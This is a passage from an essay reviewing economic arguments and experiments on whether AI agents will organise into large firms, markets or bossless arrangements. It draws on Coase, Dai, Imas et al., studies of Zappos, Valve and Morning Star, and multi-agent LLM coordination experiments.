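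Suppose the warehouse has 200 tasks, and A is deciding which to direct itself and which to buy from independent agents. Buying a task costs 5 on top of the work itself. Directing the first task costs 0.1, the second 0.2 and so on, because each additional task stretches A's attention further. A will direct 50 tasks and buy the rest. If AI halves the cost of buying, A will direct only 25. If it instead halves the cost of directing, A will direct 100. If it halves both, A will still direct 50.

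AI could plausibly lower both the cost of buying and the cost of directing, so the result depends on which falls by the larger proportion. If the cost of buying fell by 80%, markets would work far better than they do now. But if the cost of directing fell by 90% at the same time, A would direct twice as many tasks as before.

### Cheaper markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents may soon be able to do much of the work that creates transaction costs very cheaply, such as comparing prices and checking that the other side keeps to a contract. An agent can ask for many quotes at once, and it can keep a negotiation going for months because it is limited by computing power rather than a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to considerably change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

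Agents could also use allocation methods that are too laborious for people. One is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Suppose a hundred drivers want to work with a hundred lorry owners. Each driver applies to its favourite owner. Each owner provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no driver is rejected. No driver and owner would then both prefer each other to their partners, and the drivers can't gain by lying about their preferences.

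The method doesn't require anyone to assign the drivers, but each driver may have to rank a hundred options. Shahidi and colleagues think this effort has kept many job markets from using the method. An AI agent could do the ranking from a description of what its user wants.

A market can also work worse when it is easier to apply. If 100 drivers each apply to five of 100 owners, the owners have to read 500 applications. If applying takes no effort or money, each driver might as well apply to every owner. The owners then have 10,000 applications to read, none of which shows a particular interest in the owner who receives it. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of congestion, and also expect some sellers to make their prices harder to compare. A platform could reduce the congestion without a boss by charging a fee for each application.

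A market of many specialists also needs their systems to work together. Connecting every pair takes 45 connections for ten specialists and 499,500 for a thousand. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that a shared protocol solves this problem because each specialist connects only to the protocol. A thousand specialists then need a thousand connections, and a newcomer adds one instead of a thousand. An early example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. In a "headless firm", a user states a goal, and a thin layer of software sends the work to competing specialists and checks the results, but nobody supervises how they do the work.

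The checking may be expensive. Klein and Wieczorek assume that checking a task done by *k* specialists costs

*bk*^γ + *dqk*².

The first term is the cost of testing each contribution separately, and the second is the cost of checking that the contributions fit together. *q* is the share of specialists whose work has to fit together. Suppose the constants are *b* = 1, *d* = 1 and γ = 0.5. If 16 specialists work independently, checking costs 4. If a quarter of them depend on each other, it costs 68. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect headless firms to suit work such as research and content production, but not core financial ledgers, where all the entries have to agree.

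This resembles Wentworth's view that markets need goods that buyers can check. The formula is less useful as evidence that AI will make markets cheaper. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 rather than deriving it, and leave the main tests of their model to future work. They also disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI could help large firms too. In Williamson's 1967 model, each layer of management passes on only part of what the top intended. If each layer passes on 90%, about 59% is left after five layers. At 98%, about the same share is left after 26 layers, so better monitoring could support a much longer chain of command. Klein and Wieczorek expect this effect to prevail where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, which would include the warehouse. They expect markets to prevail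 in fields such as law and medicine, where a firm would constantly have to update its methods and an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

But a large firm can also spread that cost. If keeping up with customs law costs 100 a month, a specialist with 50 clients must charge each one 2 to cover it. A firm with 50 branches could have one department do the same work for 2 per branch. Klein and Wieczorek add that firms are slow to replace a poor department, partly because of office politics and people's careers. Agents that valued rank only as a means to other goals might have less of this problem.

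The operator of the software layer in the middle might also gain power, since it could come to control which specialists get work and what they are paid. Klein and Wieczorek call this a "thick waist" and consider it a serious risk. They predict a few massive operators and a long tail of specialists. A specialist that got all its work through one operator might have to follow that operator's instructions, despite being legally independent.

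### Copies with the same goal

Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI will favour large companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. Companies already gain from size, for example by spreading fixed costs. But human employees have their own aims, and the cost of coordinating them grows faster than their number. If all the workers were AGIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, the company could stop spending money on monitoring them and settling conflicts between them. Copies of one AGI could have the same advantage. Dai sees no reason why output wouldn't be highest if copies of one AGI controlled the whole economy.

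A shared goal would solve the bargaining problem over the forklift. Two copies that cared only about total output would have no reason to hide what an hour was worth to them, so they would make every worthwhile trade.

Dai also mentions the gain when monopolies in different industries merge. Suppose one monopoly makes pallets at a cost of 2 each and sells them to another, which can resell 12 − *P* pallets a day at a price of *P*. Because each adds its own markup, the maker charges 7 and the reseller charges 9.5, and they sell 2.5 pallets a day for a combined profit of 18.75. If they merged, they would sell 5 pallets a day at 7 each and earn a profit of 25, and buyers would also gain from the lower price.

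But the two companies could get the same result with a contract. If the maker charged 2 per pallet plus a fixed fee of 15 a day, it would earn 15 instead of 12.5, and the reseller would earn 10 instead of 6.25. Merging has an advantage only if something prevents such a contract, for example if the two companies don't know each other's costs and revenues.

The economist Robin Hanson has objected that many factors besides shared values affect coordination, so agents with perfectly matching values could still coordinate badly. For example, two copies that run the same program on the same information could still get stuck in the warehouse aisle, because they will both go or both wait unless something distinguishes them. This may partly explain why the nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment all chose the same server.

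A commenter on Dai's post who had worked in large companies raised a similar problem. The commenter had shared the company's goals, but its plan was too large and complicated to understand easily. Dai replied that a company with fully aligned workers could let each division operate like a separate firm, an idea Dai takes from Hanson. The chief executive would look for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions. The commenter worried that the company would lose the benefit of seeing which independent firms succeed. Dai answered that it could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost money, though it would also have to judge how much each division helped the others.

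Hadfield and Koh also argue that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth seem to come from human limitations. People can't put everything they know into words, and most dislike work, so employers have to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. A firm can also use data from its agents' work to improve them, and copy each improvement to all of them. This could give larger firms lower costs.

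Firms might also expand into more industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine or divide their capabilities. If AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm, and different markets start to need similar capabilities, the model's economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly expect AI to favour central control, because it makes local knowledge easier to transfer.

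Some of these changes would help markets as much as firms. Two companies' agents could exchange messages as quickly as two agents in the same company. Agents from different companies might have less reason to be honest with each other, though, so the argument for large firms depends heavily on the agents inside a firm sharing a goal. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that developers can't be sure what goals their AI agents have.

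Copies of the same agent don't necessarily share a goal. If ten copies each want to maximize their own score, they will compete whenever one can gain at another's expense. They would have the same reasons to shirk or lie as any other selfish agents, and a firm that used them would need a way to stop them.

### When coordination no longer limits a firm's size

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model how AI might affect the size of firms. They distinguish competence, which is how good agents are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, a firm with *m* workers produces

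*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

per worker. *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is its workers' average coordination ability. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The third combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of having to pay attention to more of them. If *y* is below 1, this factor shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker is highest at a size of

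1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1.

The following table shows the best size for several values of *y*:

| Coordination ability (*y*) | Best size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × *L* |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 × *L* |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 × *L* |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × *L* |
| Above 1 | No upper limit | Keeps rising with size |

The human coders in the example have a *y* of 0.75, so twelve of them do best in two firms of six. The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence. If agents became ten times better at their tasks but no better at working together, each would produce ten times as much, but the best firm size would stay the same. In this model, greater ability leads to larger firms only if it includes better coordination.

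As long as *y* is below 1, being the wrong size often does a firm little harm. When *y* is 0.97, a firm with 20 workers produces only about 2% less per worker than one with 57. Slightly cheaper trade between firms could outweigh that difference.

When *y* is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per agent, but the advantage can be modest. If *y* is 1.05, a firm with a million agents produces about 41% more per agent than a firm with a thousand. It would also be hard to tell from small experiments whether *y* is above 1. Raising *y* from 0.99 to 1.01 removes the limit on the firm's best size, but with ten agents it increases output by only about 5%.

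A giant firm also needs enough customers. Imas and colleagues study what happens as demand grows without limit. If AI coordination is below the threshold, every firm's market share shrinks towards zero, but if it is above the threshold, nearly all output comes from firms about as large as the market. In their example of a niche market, where customers want at most 200 units, an all-human firm survives alongside one that employs both humans and AI, even with AI above the threshold.

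Once an AI firm supplies a whole market, further gains in competence can reduce the number of agents it needs. Suppose customers want 1,000 units a day. The firm needs 100 agents if each makes 10 units a day, but only ten if each makes 100. It could then supply the whole market with no more agents than the warehouse has.

The model also assumes that firms can make unlimited copies of AI agents at a constant cost per copy, and that the most efficient arrangement of firms prevails. A proposed arrangement replaces the current one if it leaves everyone at least as well off, counting any payments to those who would otherwise lose. Real agents may find it harder to switch, because those who would lose have to believe that the others will pay.

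Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios rather than forecasts. They think regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from taking over. They also consider current AI agents fairly poor at coordinating, and say that whether AI will cross the threshold is an empirical question.

Another limitation is that agents in the model can build only on the work of colleagues in the same firm. If independent specialists could use a shared protocol to build on each other's work just as well, they could get the same benefit without merging. The model therefore shows how better coordination within firms could make them larger, but it doesn't compare this with the effect of easier trade between firms, and the answer to Coase's question depends on both.

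### Large firms without a chain of command

In Coase's account, the larger a firm is, the more work its employer directs. This may not be true of AI firms. Imas and colleagues deliberately leave the firm's internal hierarchy unspecified, so their model doesn't show whether anyone in a giant firm would give orders.

In their example, a human coordinator is bad at coding and writing and would produce only about 2 units alone. Adding one to a firm of six specialists increases the firm's output by about 8 units, because the coordinator raises the firm's average coordination ability. The coordinator could equally be a manager who tells the specialists what to do or a colleague who keeps everyone informed.

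A firm with a million AI agents could have layers of managers, let its agents bid for forklifts and computing time in an internal market, or have them all follow the same protocol. Dai's company of nearly independent divisions would be somewhere in between, with a chief executive who rarely had to intervene.

In one version of Dai's argument, the AI workers want whatever the chief executive wants. They would obey the chief executive, so the company would still have someone in command, although it might need few managers in between. But these workers would obey because someone built them to want what the chief executive wants, so this doesn't show that agents with their own goals would agree to such an arrangement.

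An economy of small firms could also contain a lot of command. Each firm could have a strict boss, or all of them could depend for work on one operator that made following its instructions a condition of every contract. Agent A could sell the warehouse's forklifts to the other nine agents, making them nine separate businesses, and still use their contracts to decide what each of them does every morning.

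## What human organisations without bosses show

A company can keep one owner while taking away its managers' right to give orders. Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, reviewed 95 articles on attempts to reduce hierarchy. They call an organization self-managing if it formally abolishes the relationship between manager and subordinate at every level, so that everyone has some decision rights that nobody can override just by being the boss.

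The people in these organizations may care about status, have limited attention and worry about their careers, so some of what happened there would not happen among agents that valued rank only as a means to other goals.

### Three companies without managers

Zappos, an online retailer with more than a thousand employees, adopted a system called Holacracy in 2013. Its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, had seen output per employee fall as the company grew. He thought cities, which organize themselves, become more productive per person as they grow, and hoped a self-organizing company would too. Under Holacracy, written roles replace managers' instructions. Employees decide for themselves how to carry out their roles, and anyone can propose changes to their work group's roles, which take effect if the group consents. Within two years the average employee had 7.4 roles instead of one, so Zappos had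 more than 7,000 roles to keep up to date. Lee and Edmondson attribute the increase mostly to roles being defined more narrowly, rather than to employees doing more work.

Morning Star, a tomato processor, began developing its own system in the 1990s. Its employees sign contracts with each other that set out their responsibilities, their goals and how to measure their performance. They renegotiate the contracts at least once a year, and elected committees settle disputes.

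At Valve, which makes computer games, employees choose which project to join, and the company develops the games that attract enough staff. Project teams have temporary leaders. The chief executive, Gabe Newell, has no more formal say over which games go ahead than any other developer.

The three companies moved different decision rights:

| Decision | Zappos | Morning Star | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
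| How to do the work | Each employee | Each employee | Each employee |
| Who has which role | Work group, by consent | Employees, by contract | Project team |
| Staffing and pay | Senior staff hire and fire | Teams start hiring and firing; elected committee sets pay | Employees evaluate each other |
| Company strategy | Not covered by Holacracy's rules | Founder and chief executive | Employees, by choosing projects |

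Some of these organisations kept a right to command. If senior staff can fire D, D has a reason to please them even if they can't tell it what to do. At Zappos, the chief executive introduced the new system and could presumably withdraw it. This resembles the promises to delegate that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy studied. Lee and Edmondson think written rules make such promises harder to break, because people are more likely to challenge a boss who keeps violating the rules. Rational agents could use written rules in the same way.

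Former employees said informal status strongly influenced decisions at Valve. One compared the company to a high school, with "popular kids that had acquired power". People's interest in popularity may explain part of this, but a similar pattern could develop without it. If a project needs five agents, each may follow one particular agent's choice of project just because it expects the others to. That agent then chooses the projects without having any right to give orders.

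It is hard to say whether removing managers made these companies more successful. Lee and Edmondson describe Valve as one of the largest and most successful makers of computer games, but they found little data on how well less hierarchical companies perform. Most research on these companies' flexibility and innovation consists of case studies, and a bossless company that fails early is less likely to become a famous case.

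Size is another limitation. Lee and Edmondson note that Zappos isn't extremely large or complex. Mondragon, a group of worker-owned cooperatives, employs more than 70,000 people, but it still has leaders, whom their subordinates can replace. Workers elect representatives at each level, and leaders rotate to stop status rankings from becoming fixed. The warehouse agents could likewise elect A for a month at a time, which would give them someone to settle disputes over the forklift without making A's position permanent.

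### Whether change favours command

Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein think the enthusiasm for bossless companies has gone too far. In *Rethinking Hierarchy* (MIT Sloan Management Review), they argue that managers are still needed, especially where conditions change quickly and a company's parts depend on each other. They want managers to set clear rules and choose carefully when to intervene, and they think the best balance varies between companies.

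Lee and Edmondson cite a long line of research that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that hierarchy works well in stable conditions and badly in changing ones. Both views could be right about different kinds of change. D can deal with a broken shelf faster without asking A, but a flood that closes half the building may call for a single announcement to all ten agents, and neither case depends on human psychology.

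The COVID-19 pandemic was a shock of the second kind for many organizations. Chana Schoenberger describes Michael Lee's plans to study a decentralized organization that suddenly had to impose more hierarchy to survive the pandemic. Some workers saw this as a betrayal and began to doubt the organization's commitment to equality. Agents without such feelings might still respond similarly, since a boss who has taken back decision rights once may do so again.

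One reason Foss and Klein give for delegating is that everyone wants autonomy, so companies get more creativity from people who have it. This would apply less to agents that valued autonomy only as a means to other goals. They wouldn't work better merely because they had more freedom, though delegating to them could still help if they knew things their managers didn't.

### Start-ups with few managers

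*The myth of the flat start-up* (Saerom Lee, 2022) compares start-ups with more and fewer levels of management in a large sample of game developers. Flatter start-ups had more creative success, which Lee defines in terms of novelty, but less commercial success. According to Lee, a flat structure overwhelms the few managers with the work of directing everyone, while their subordinates drift into power struggles and aimless exploration. Founders choose their own structures, so part of the difference might reflect what kind of founder prefers few managers.

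In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why startups need hierarchical structure*, Lee said that the most successful companies that start out flat usually add managers when they reach about 20 or 30 employees. Limited attention could explain such a threshold. Suppose a founder has 40 hours a week to direct people, and each person needs two hours. The founder can direct 20 people alone and needs managers to direct more. An AI with the same 40 hours that needed only six minutes per subordinate could direct 400 by itself. In this example, greater attention would remove the need for middle managers but leave everyone under the same boss.

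The power struggles are less clearly specific to humans. Lee says employees without managers may compete for projects until it gets out of control, and that men, who are usually the majority, tend to gain influence and take the most promising ones. *The trouble with self managing teams*, an article from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, describes a chain of beauty shops where women sold more than men but earned 24% less. Agents without gender or a desire for status would have no reason to produce these particular inequalities. They would still compete for the best projects if those projects paid more, and the agents with the most allies would probably win.

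People who expect to lose such contests may prefer a formal hierarchy. In a field experiment with 8,000 job candidates, Lee and co-authors found that advertising a flat structure reduced women's share of applicants by 25%. If this happened because women expected unfair treatment, an agent that valued rank only as a means could make the same choice. It might accept a boss who assigned projects by a known rule rather than compete for them against a stronger group.

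Simulations can separate some of these effects from human psychology. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Hierarchies in Organisations Aren’t All Bad* describes a computer model of teams whose members have to coordinate their choices. In the hierarchical teams, the boss was no wiser than the subordinates and couldn't fully control them, but influenced them more than they influenced the boss. These teams settled on a plan faster than flat teams, though they could miss the best plan.

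Suppose a hierarchical team takes two days to find a plan worth 8 a day, while a flat team takes ten days to find one worth 10. The hierarchical team is ahead for the first 42 days, so it does better if conditions change more often than every 42 days. Status and career concerns play no part in the model, so they don't explain this advantage. But the subordinates follow the boss because they were built to, so the model doesn't explain why an agent free to refuse would obey.

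A reader commenting on the INSEAD article offered the company Haier as a counterexample, saying it had divided 70,000 employees into 4,000 small enterprises that work together well. If those figures are right, the average unit has about 18 people, slightly fewer than the number at which Lee's flat start-ups usually add managers. Dividing a company into small units may therefore be another way to deal with limited attention, provided the units can coordinate.

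### Hierarchy and team performance

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams tended to perform slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and to be slightly less viable (−0.11), where viability is roughly a team's capacity to keep working together. If hierarchy and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.08 means that a team with more hierarchy than average has about a 47% chance of performing better than average, compared with 53% for a team with less.

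Greer and colleagues trace the harm to conflict. Hierarchy did more damage when team members had different skills and when their ranks could change. Their earlier results also suggested more damage when membership was unstable, but this finding disappeared after they corrected a coding error. They had expected hierarchy to help teams coordinate, particularly when tasks were complex or required members to rely on each other, but the data didn't support this. Hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous.

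This counts against the idea that command generally helps teams coordinate, but it isn't a direct test of a chain of command. The studies measured features such as how unequal or centralised a team was, so a team could count as hierarchical without anyone giving orders. Many teams can also turn to a boss outside the team if they can't agree. Lee and Edmondson raise a similar problem with research on other ways to coordinate, most of which was done in organisations where managers could still step in.

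Agents that didn't want rank for its own sake would have less to fight about, but they would still fight over ranks that brought other benefits. Suppose taking A's place is worth 10 to D, and a challenge has a 30% chance of success. D can expect to gain from challenging A if the effort and harm involved add up to less than 3, even if D doesn't care about being in charge. A fixed ranking would prevent these challenges, but it would also keep A in place after a better leader became available. A rota would avoid both the challenges and a permanent boss.

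*A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* combined 50 results from 3,198 teams and found that teams with more shared leadership performed better. The correlation was stronger when researchers mapped who led whom than when they asked members about the team as a whole. But good teams may find it easier to share leadership, in which case sharing it wouldn't necessarily improve a bad team.

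The Smith School of Business article describes a study comparing self-managing teams with traditionally led ones. The study found that self-managing teams could suffer when their members had different "goal orientations", or ways of approaching a task's goals. AI agents from different developers might have similar difficulties, even if none of them cared about status.

### How volunteers acquire rulers

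By 1915, the sociologist Robert Michels had argued that large membership organizations come under the control of a small group whose interests diverge from those of other members, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Wikis seem like a good place to look for exceptions, because volunteers write them and anyone can join.

In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested the idea on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. They focused on administrators, who hold formal authority. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. If Shaw and Hill used natural logarithms, their estimate implies that a wiki with ten times as many contributors had about 38% lower odds of adding an administrator in a given week, other things being equal.

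Administrators in larger wikis also did more of the administrative work and deleted more of the contributions from experienced members. Shaw and Hill estimate that a 1% increase in accounts went with a 3% increase in administrators' administrative edits, even after allowing for the total number of such edits. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because at that rate doubling the number of accounts would multiply the administrators' share of the work by about eight, which is impossible if they already did more than an eighth of it.

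Shaw and Hill take the deletions as a sign that administrators' interests had diverged from those of other members. Larger wikis may instead have needed stricter editing to keep their pages consistent. Some wikis stayed more democratic than others, so Michels's law describes a tendency at most. Shaw and Hill leave the differences between wikis for later research to explain.

Pay probably doesn't explain why power became concentrated, since the contributors were volunteers. Some administrators may have enjoyed their status, but agents that valued rank only as a means to other goals could also concentrate power. Suppose three founders agree about what belongs on a wiki and make decisions by majority vote. If they appoint two administrators who disagree with them, they still win every vote by three to two, but if they appoint four, they lose by four to three. Founders who care only about the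 content would therefore have a reason to stop appointing administrators as the wiki attracts people with different views.

### Whether people crave control

Wentworth suspects that human hierarchy persists largely because people want dominance and submission for their own sake. Researchers can test part of this by seeing whether people give up money to stay in control.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports an experiment in which two people could each make an effort to learn about the available options, but only one had the right to choose. That person could keep the right or hand it over, and often kept it even when delegating would have earned them more. Those in control also put in too much effort, while many subordinates put in less than would have earned them the most.

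People might keep control for reasons other than a desire to dominate. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to separate three possible motives: power, independence from others and self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control itself, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. This fits poorly with Wentworth's explanation, though a brief experiment may not bring out the desire for dominance that a manager feels after years in charge.

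A desire for self-reliance can explain why bosses hold on to decisions, but it should also make their subordinates want to decide for themselves. Suppose A chooses the shelving plan, delegating the choice to D would raise both agents' earnings by 1, and each would pay 2 to be the one who chooses. A won't give up the decision for nothing, because it would gain 1 and lose something worth 2. But D would gain 3, so it could pay A 2 for the right to choose, and both would come out 1 ahead. If both sides value control equally, the desire for self-reliance preserves an inefficient hierarchy only when something prevents such a deal, for example because D has no money.

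Wentworth's explanation also depends on people wanting, or at least accepting, submission. Some research suggests that people don't always want to be in charge. *How to Delegate Decision-Making Strategically*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes surveys and experiments with 2,478 participants in the United States. Handing decisions to employees, rather than asking for their advice and then deciding, hurt managers' relationships with them, since employees could experience the responsibility as a burden.

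People in charge may also want to avoid responsibility. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in *Self-interest Through Delegation*, report three experiments in which participants either shared money with someone themselves or hired an agent to decide how much to share. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and often almost nothing. A purely instrumental agent wouldn't need to delegate selfish decisions to spare its conscience, but it might delegate them if others would punish it for being selfish openly.

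Lee and Edmondson offer a less psychological explanation, that managers persist because people consider them effective and see few alternatives. They point out that the modern managerial hierarchy took hold only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A taste for dominance is presumably much older, so it can't by itself explain why this hierarchy spread when it did. However, they also cite researchers who think a drive for power helps hierarchies form and last.

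If human bosses do keep control even when it leaves them worse off, agents that valued rank only as a means would have one less reason to preserve an inefficient hierarchy. But their hierarchies might also be more efficient than human ones. In the earlier example, ten agents produced 105 units a day under A's command and 120 by trading freely. Suppose 10 of the 15-unit shortfall came from A's reluctance to delegate and from subordinates working less than was in their interest. Agents that valued rank only as a means would make neither mistake, so they would produce 115 under A and gain only 5 by leaving.

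## What groups of AI agents do with and without a manager

AI agents have no careers to protect, so experiments with them avoid some of the motives that complicate the evidence from companies. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up habits of leading and following from it. Most of the experiments compare manager-led systems, in which one agent assigns the others' work, with self-organized systems, in which the agents decide their own roles and divide the work among themselves.

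These comparisons can show which arrangement produces better work. They are weaker evidence of which one the agents would choose, because the researchers usually choose for them.

### Taking turns instead of taking orders

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports more than 25,000 task runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The agents ran on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini-3-flash, GigaChat 2 Max, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. She tried eight coordination protocols, four of which imitate biological systems and await a later paper. The table shows her results for the four main protocols:

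| Protocol | How the agents divide the work | Pilot | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others then work at the same time | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order, see all earlier work and choose their own roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All announce the roles they intend to take, then all decide at once | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | All choose at once, using a record of roles in past tasks | 0.503 | – |

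The pilot used eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, with tasks from the two hardest of four levels. The later test used 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tasks that had several dependent phases, such as planning a move to a new security system. A separate language model judged each answer's accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, giving up to four marks for each. The score is the total divided by 16, so in the later test the agents that took turns averaged 14 marks and those with a coordinator about 12.3. Groups running on DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 showed similar gaps.

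Dochkina's explanation is that agents that take turns can see what the others have done, which is more useful than knowing their intentions or following one agent's plan. In the warehouse, E would read D's finished delivery schedule, notice that nobody had dealt with returns, and handle them.

However, the agents under a coordinator all worked at once, so they couldn't see each other's results. The experiment therefore changed both who chose the roles and whether agents could see finished work. A coordinator that handed out jobs one at a time, after reading each result, might have done just as well. When all the agents had to act at the same time, the groups with a coordinator did much better than the leaderless ones. Dochkina attributes the poor result of the Shared protocol to agents choosing the same roles.

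Taking turns is also slow. If each step takes a minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes, but with a coordinator they can finish in two, one to assign the work and one for everyone to do it.

Dochkina imposed the order in which the agents worked, but it gave no agent the right to direct those after it, so it was a fixed protocol rather than a chain of command. The agents also had little reason to dispute the order, since no position brought a greater reward than another. If the first agent to choose could have kept the most profitable job, the agents might have needed a way to settle who went first.

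The agents formed some structure without instructions. Dochkina measures "hierarchy depth" by the longest chain of agents that depend on each other. This depth rose from 1.0 to 2.0 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents, and from about 1.2 on the simplest tasks to about 1.6 on the hardest. She describes this as at most two layers of management. But an agent that needs another's results isn't necessarily taking orders from it, so these chains are closer to an information hierarchy than a command hierarchy.

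Letting agents choose their own roles didn't help every model. In another test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that self-organization requires a capable model, which fits Wentworth's view that better agents have less use for hierarchy. Yet GLM-5 also scored higher when agents took turns (0.800) than under a coordinator (0.713), so it seems to have needed some structure but not necessarily a manager.

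All of these scores come from language models, which may score longer answers higher. If taking turns leads agents to write more, length could account for part of its advantage. Dochkina considers it a priority to have people mark a sample of the answers. The tasks were also artificial.

### When a manager helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested groups on tasks with more objective measures of success. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and groups the same tools and computation limit. In manager-led groups, one agent split up the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. In peer groups, the agents discussed their findings in rounds until they reached a consensus. In independent groups, the agents worked separately, and another step joined their answers without checking them.

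The table shows how much each arrangement changed the success rate compared with a single agent:

| Task | Manager-led | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |
| Fixing software | −3% | −5% | −15% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read company filings while another looked at the news and a third studied the firm's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, and every kind of group did worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent only had to look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A manager-led group had one agent research the recipe, another check the stock and a third craft the wall, although the recipe took no time to look up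 and every agent could already see the stock.

Peer groups did better than manager-led groups on three of the five sets of tasks and worse on two. With each set weighted equally, peer groups succeeded about 49% of the time, manager-led groups 47% and single agents 48%. Independent groups came last on all five. For these tasks, being able to exchange findings mattered much more than having a manager. This helps explain Dochkina's results, in which the best protocol let agents see each other's finished work.

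On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, manager-led groups did 19% worse than single agents, while independent groups did about 2% better. Kim and colleagues suggest that tasks with so few tools give a manager little to organize.

A manager might still help by catching mistakes before they spread, but the evidence is weak. Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination. By this measure, failures grew 4.4-fold under a manager, 7.8-fold among peers and 17.2-fold in independent groups. Final results differed far less, with groups failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The measure of spreading errors also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other factors.

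Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. There was less room for improvement, and coordination still used computation. More capable models will pass this point on more tasks, and the most advanced models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The 45% result partly supports Wentworth's view that a sufficiently capable agent would have no use for subordinates, but the alternative here is one agent working alone rather than a market of equals.

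### A planner against a market

Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* compares a manager with a market in an experiment on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. The manager, a strong model, split each task among three workers, had their answers criticized and revised the result. In the market, three models bid for each task. A judge checked the winning bidder's answer, the system updated that model's reputation, and another model could try if the answer failed.

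| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Reasoning tasks only | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong model alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Planner with three workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |
| Market among three models | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |

The market matched the strong model's quality for less money, and it beat the planner at about a quarter of the cost. Its quality advantage over the planner came from the five reasoning tasks, where it gained 9.5 more points in total. Judging by the averages, the two were about level on the other ten tasks. Much of the difference may come from one probability problem that only the market solved.

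Strange Loop Canon acknowledges the small sample and attributes the market's success on such problems to its retries. A planner could also have ordered a second worker to start over. If the retries made the difference, the comparison is weaker evidence for the benefits of markets than for the benefits of letting several agents try the same problem.

The market also matched models to tasks poorly. Some models were overconfident and others underconfident, and none could predict well what solving a problem would take. In 4 of the 15 coding runs, no model did the task. A boss could have told one of them to do it, which is the advantage of authority in Simon's account. Agents that knew their own abilities better would presumably bid better, but that knowledge would also help a planner decide which of them to ask.

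### Teams that share what works

Agents can also work towards the same goal without bidding or taking orders. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), identical agents shared a log, a list of results and a set of files. No agent assigned roles. Before starting, each agent claimed a numbered slot and chose an approach that differed from those already claimed. An agent could adopt another's approach only if that approach was clearly better, and then had to keep some variation of its own.

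The researchers tested these teams on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five completed 8.0% of games. When five agents worked separately, at least one completed the game only 2.2% of the time, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. In one game, none of 64 agents working alone succeeded, but 65% of the teams did. Teams of five never completed 21 of the 25 games, so the gains were concentrated in the other four. Newer models perform much better on the whole set than Claude Sonnet 4.6 does.

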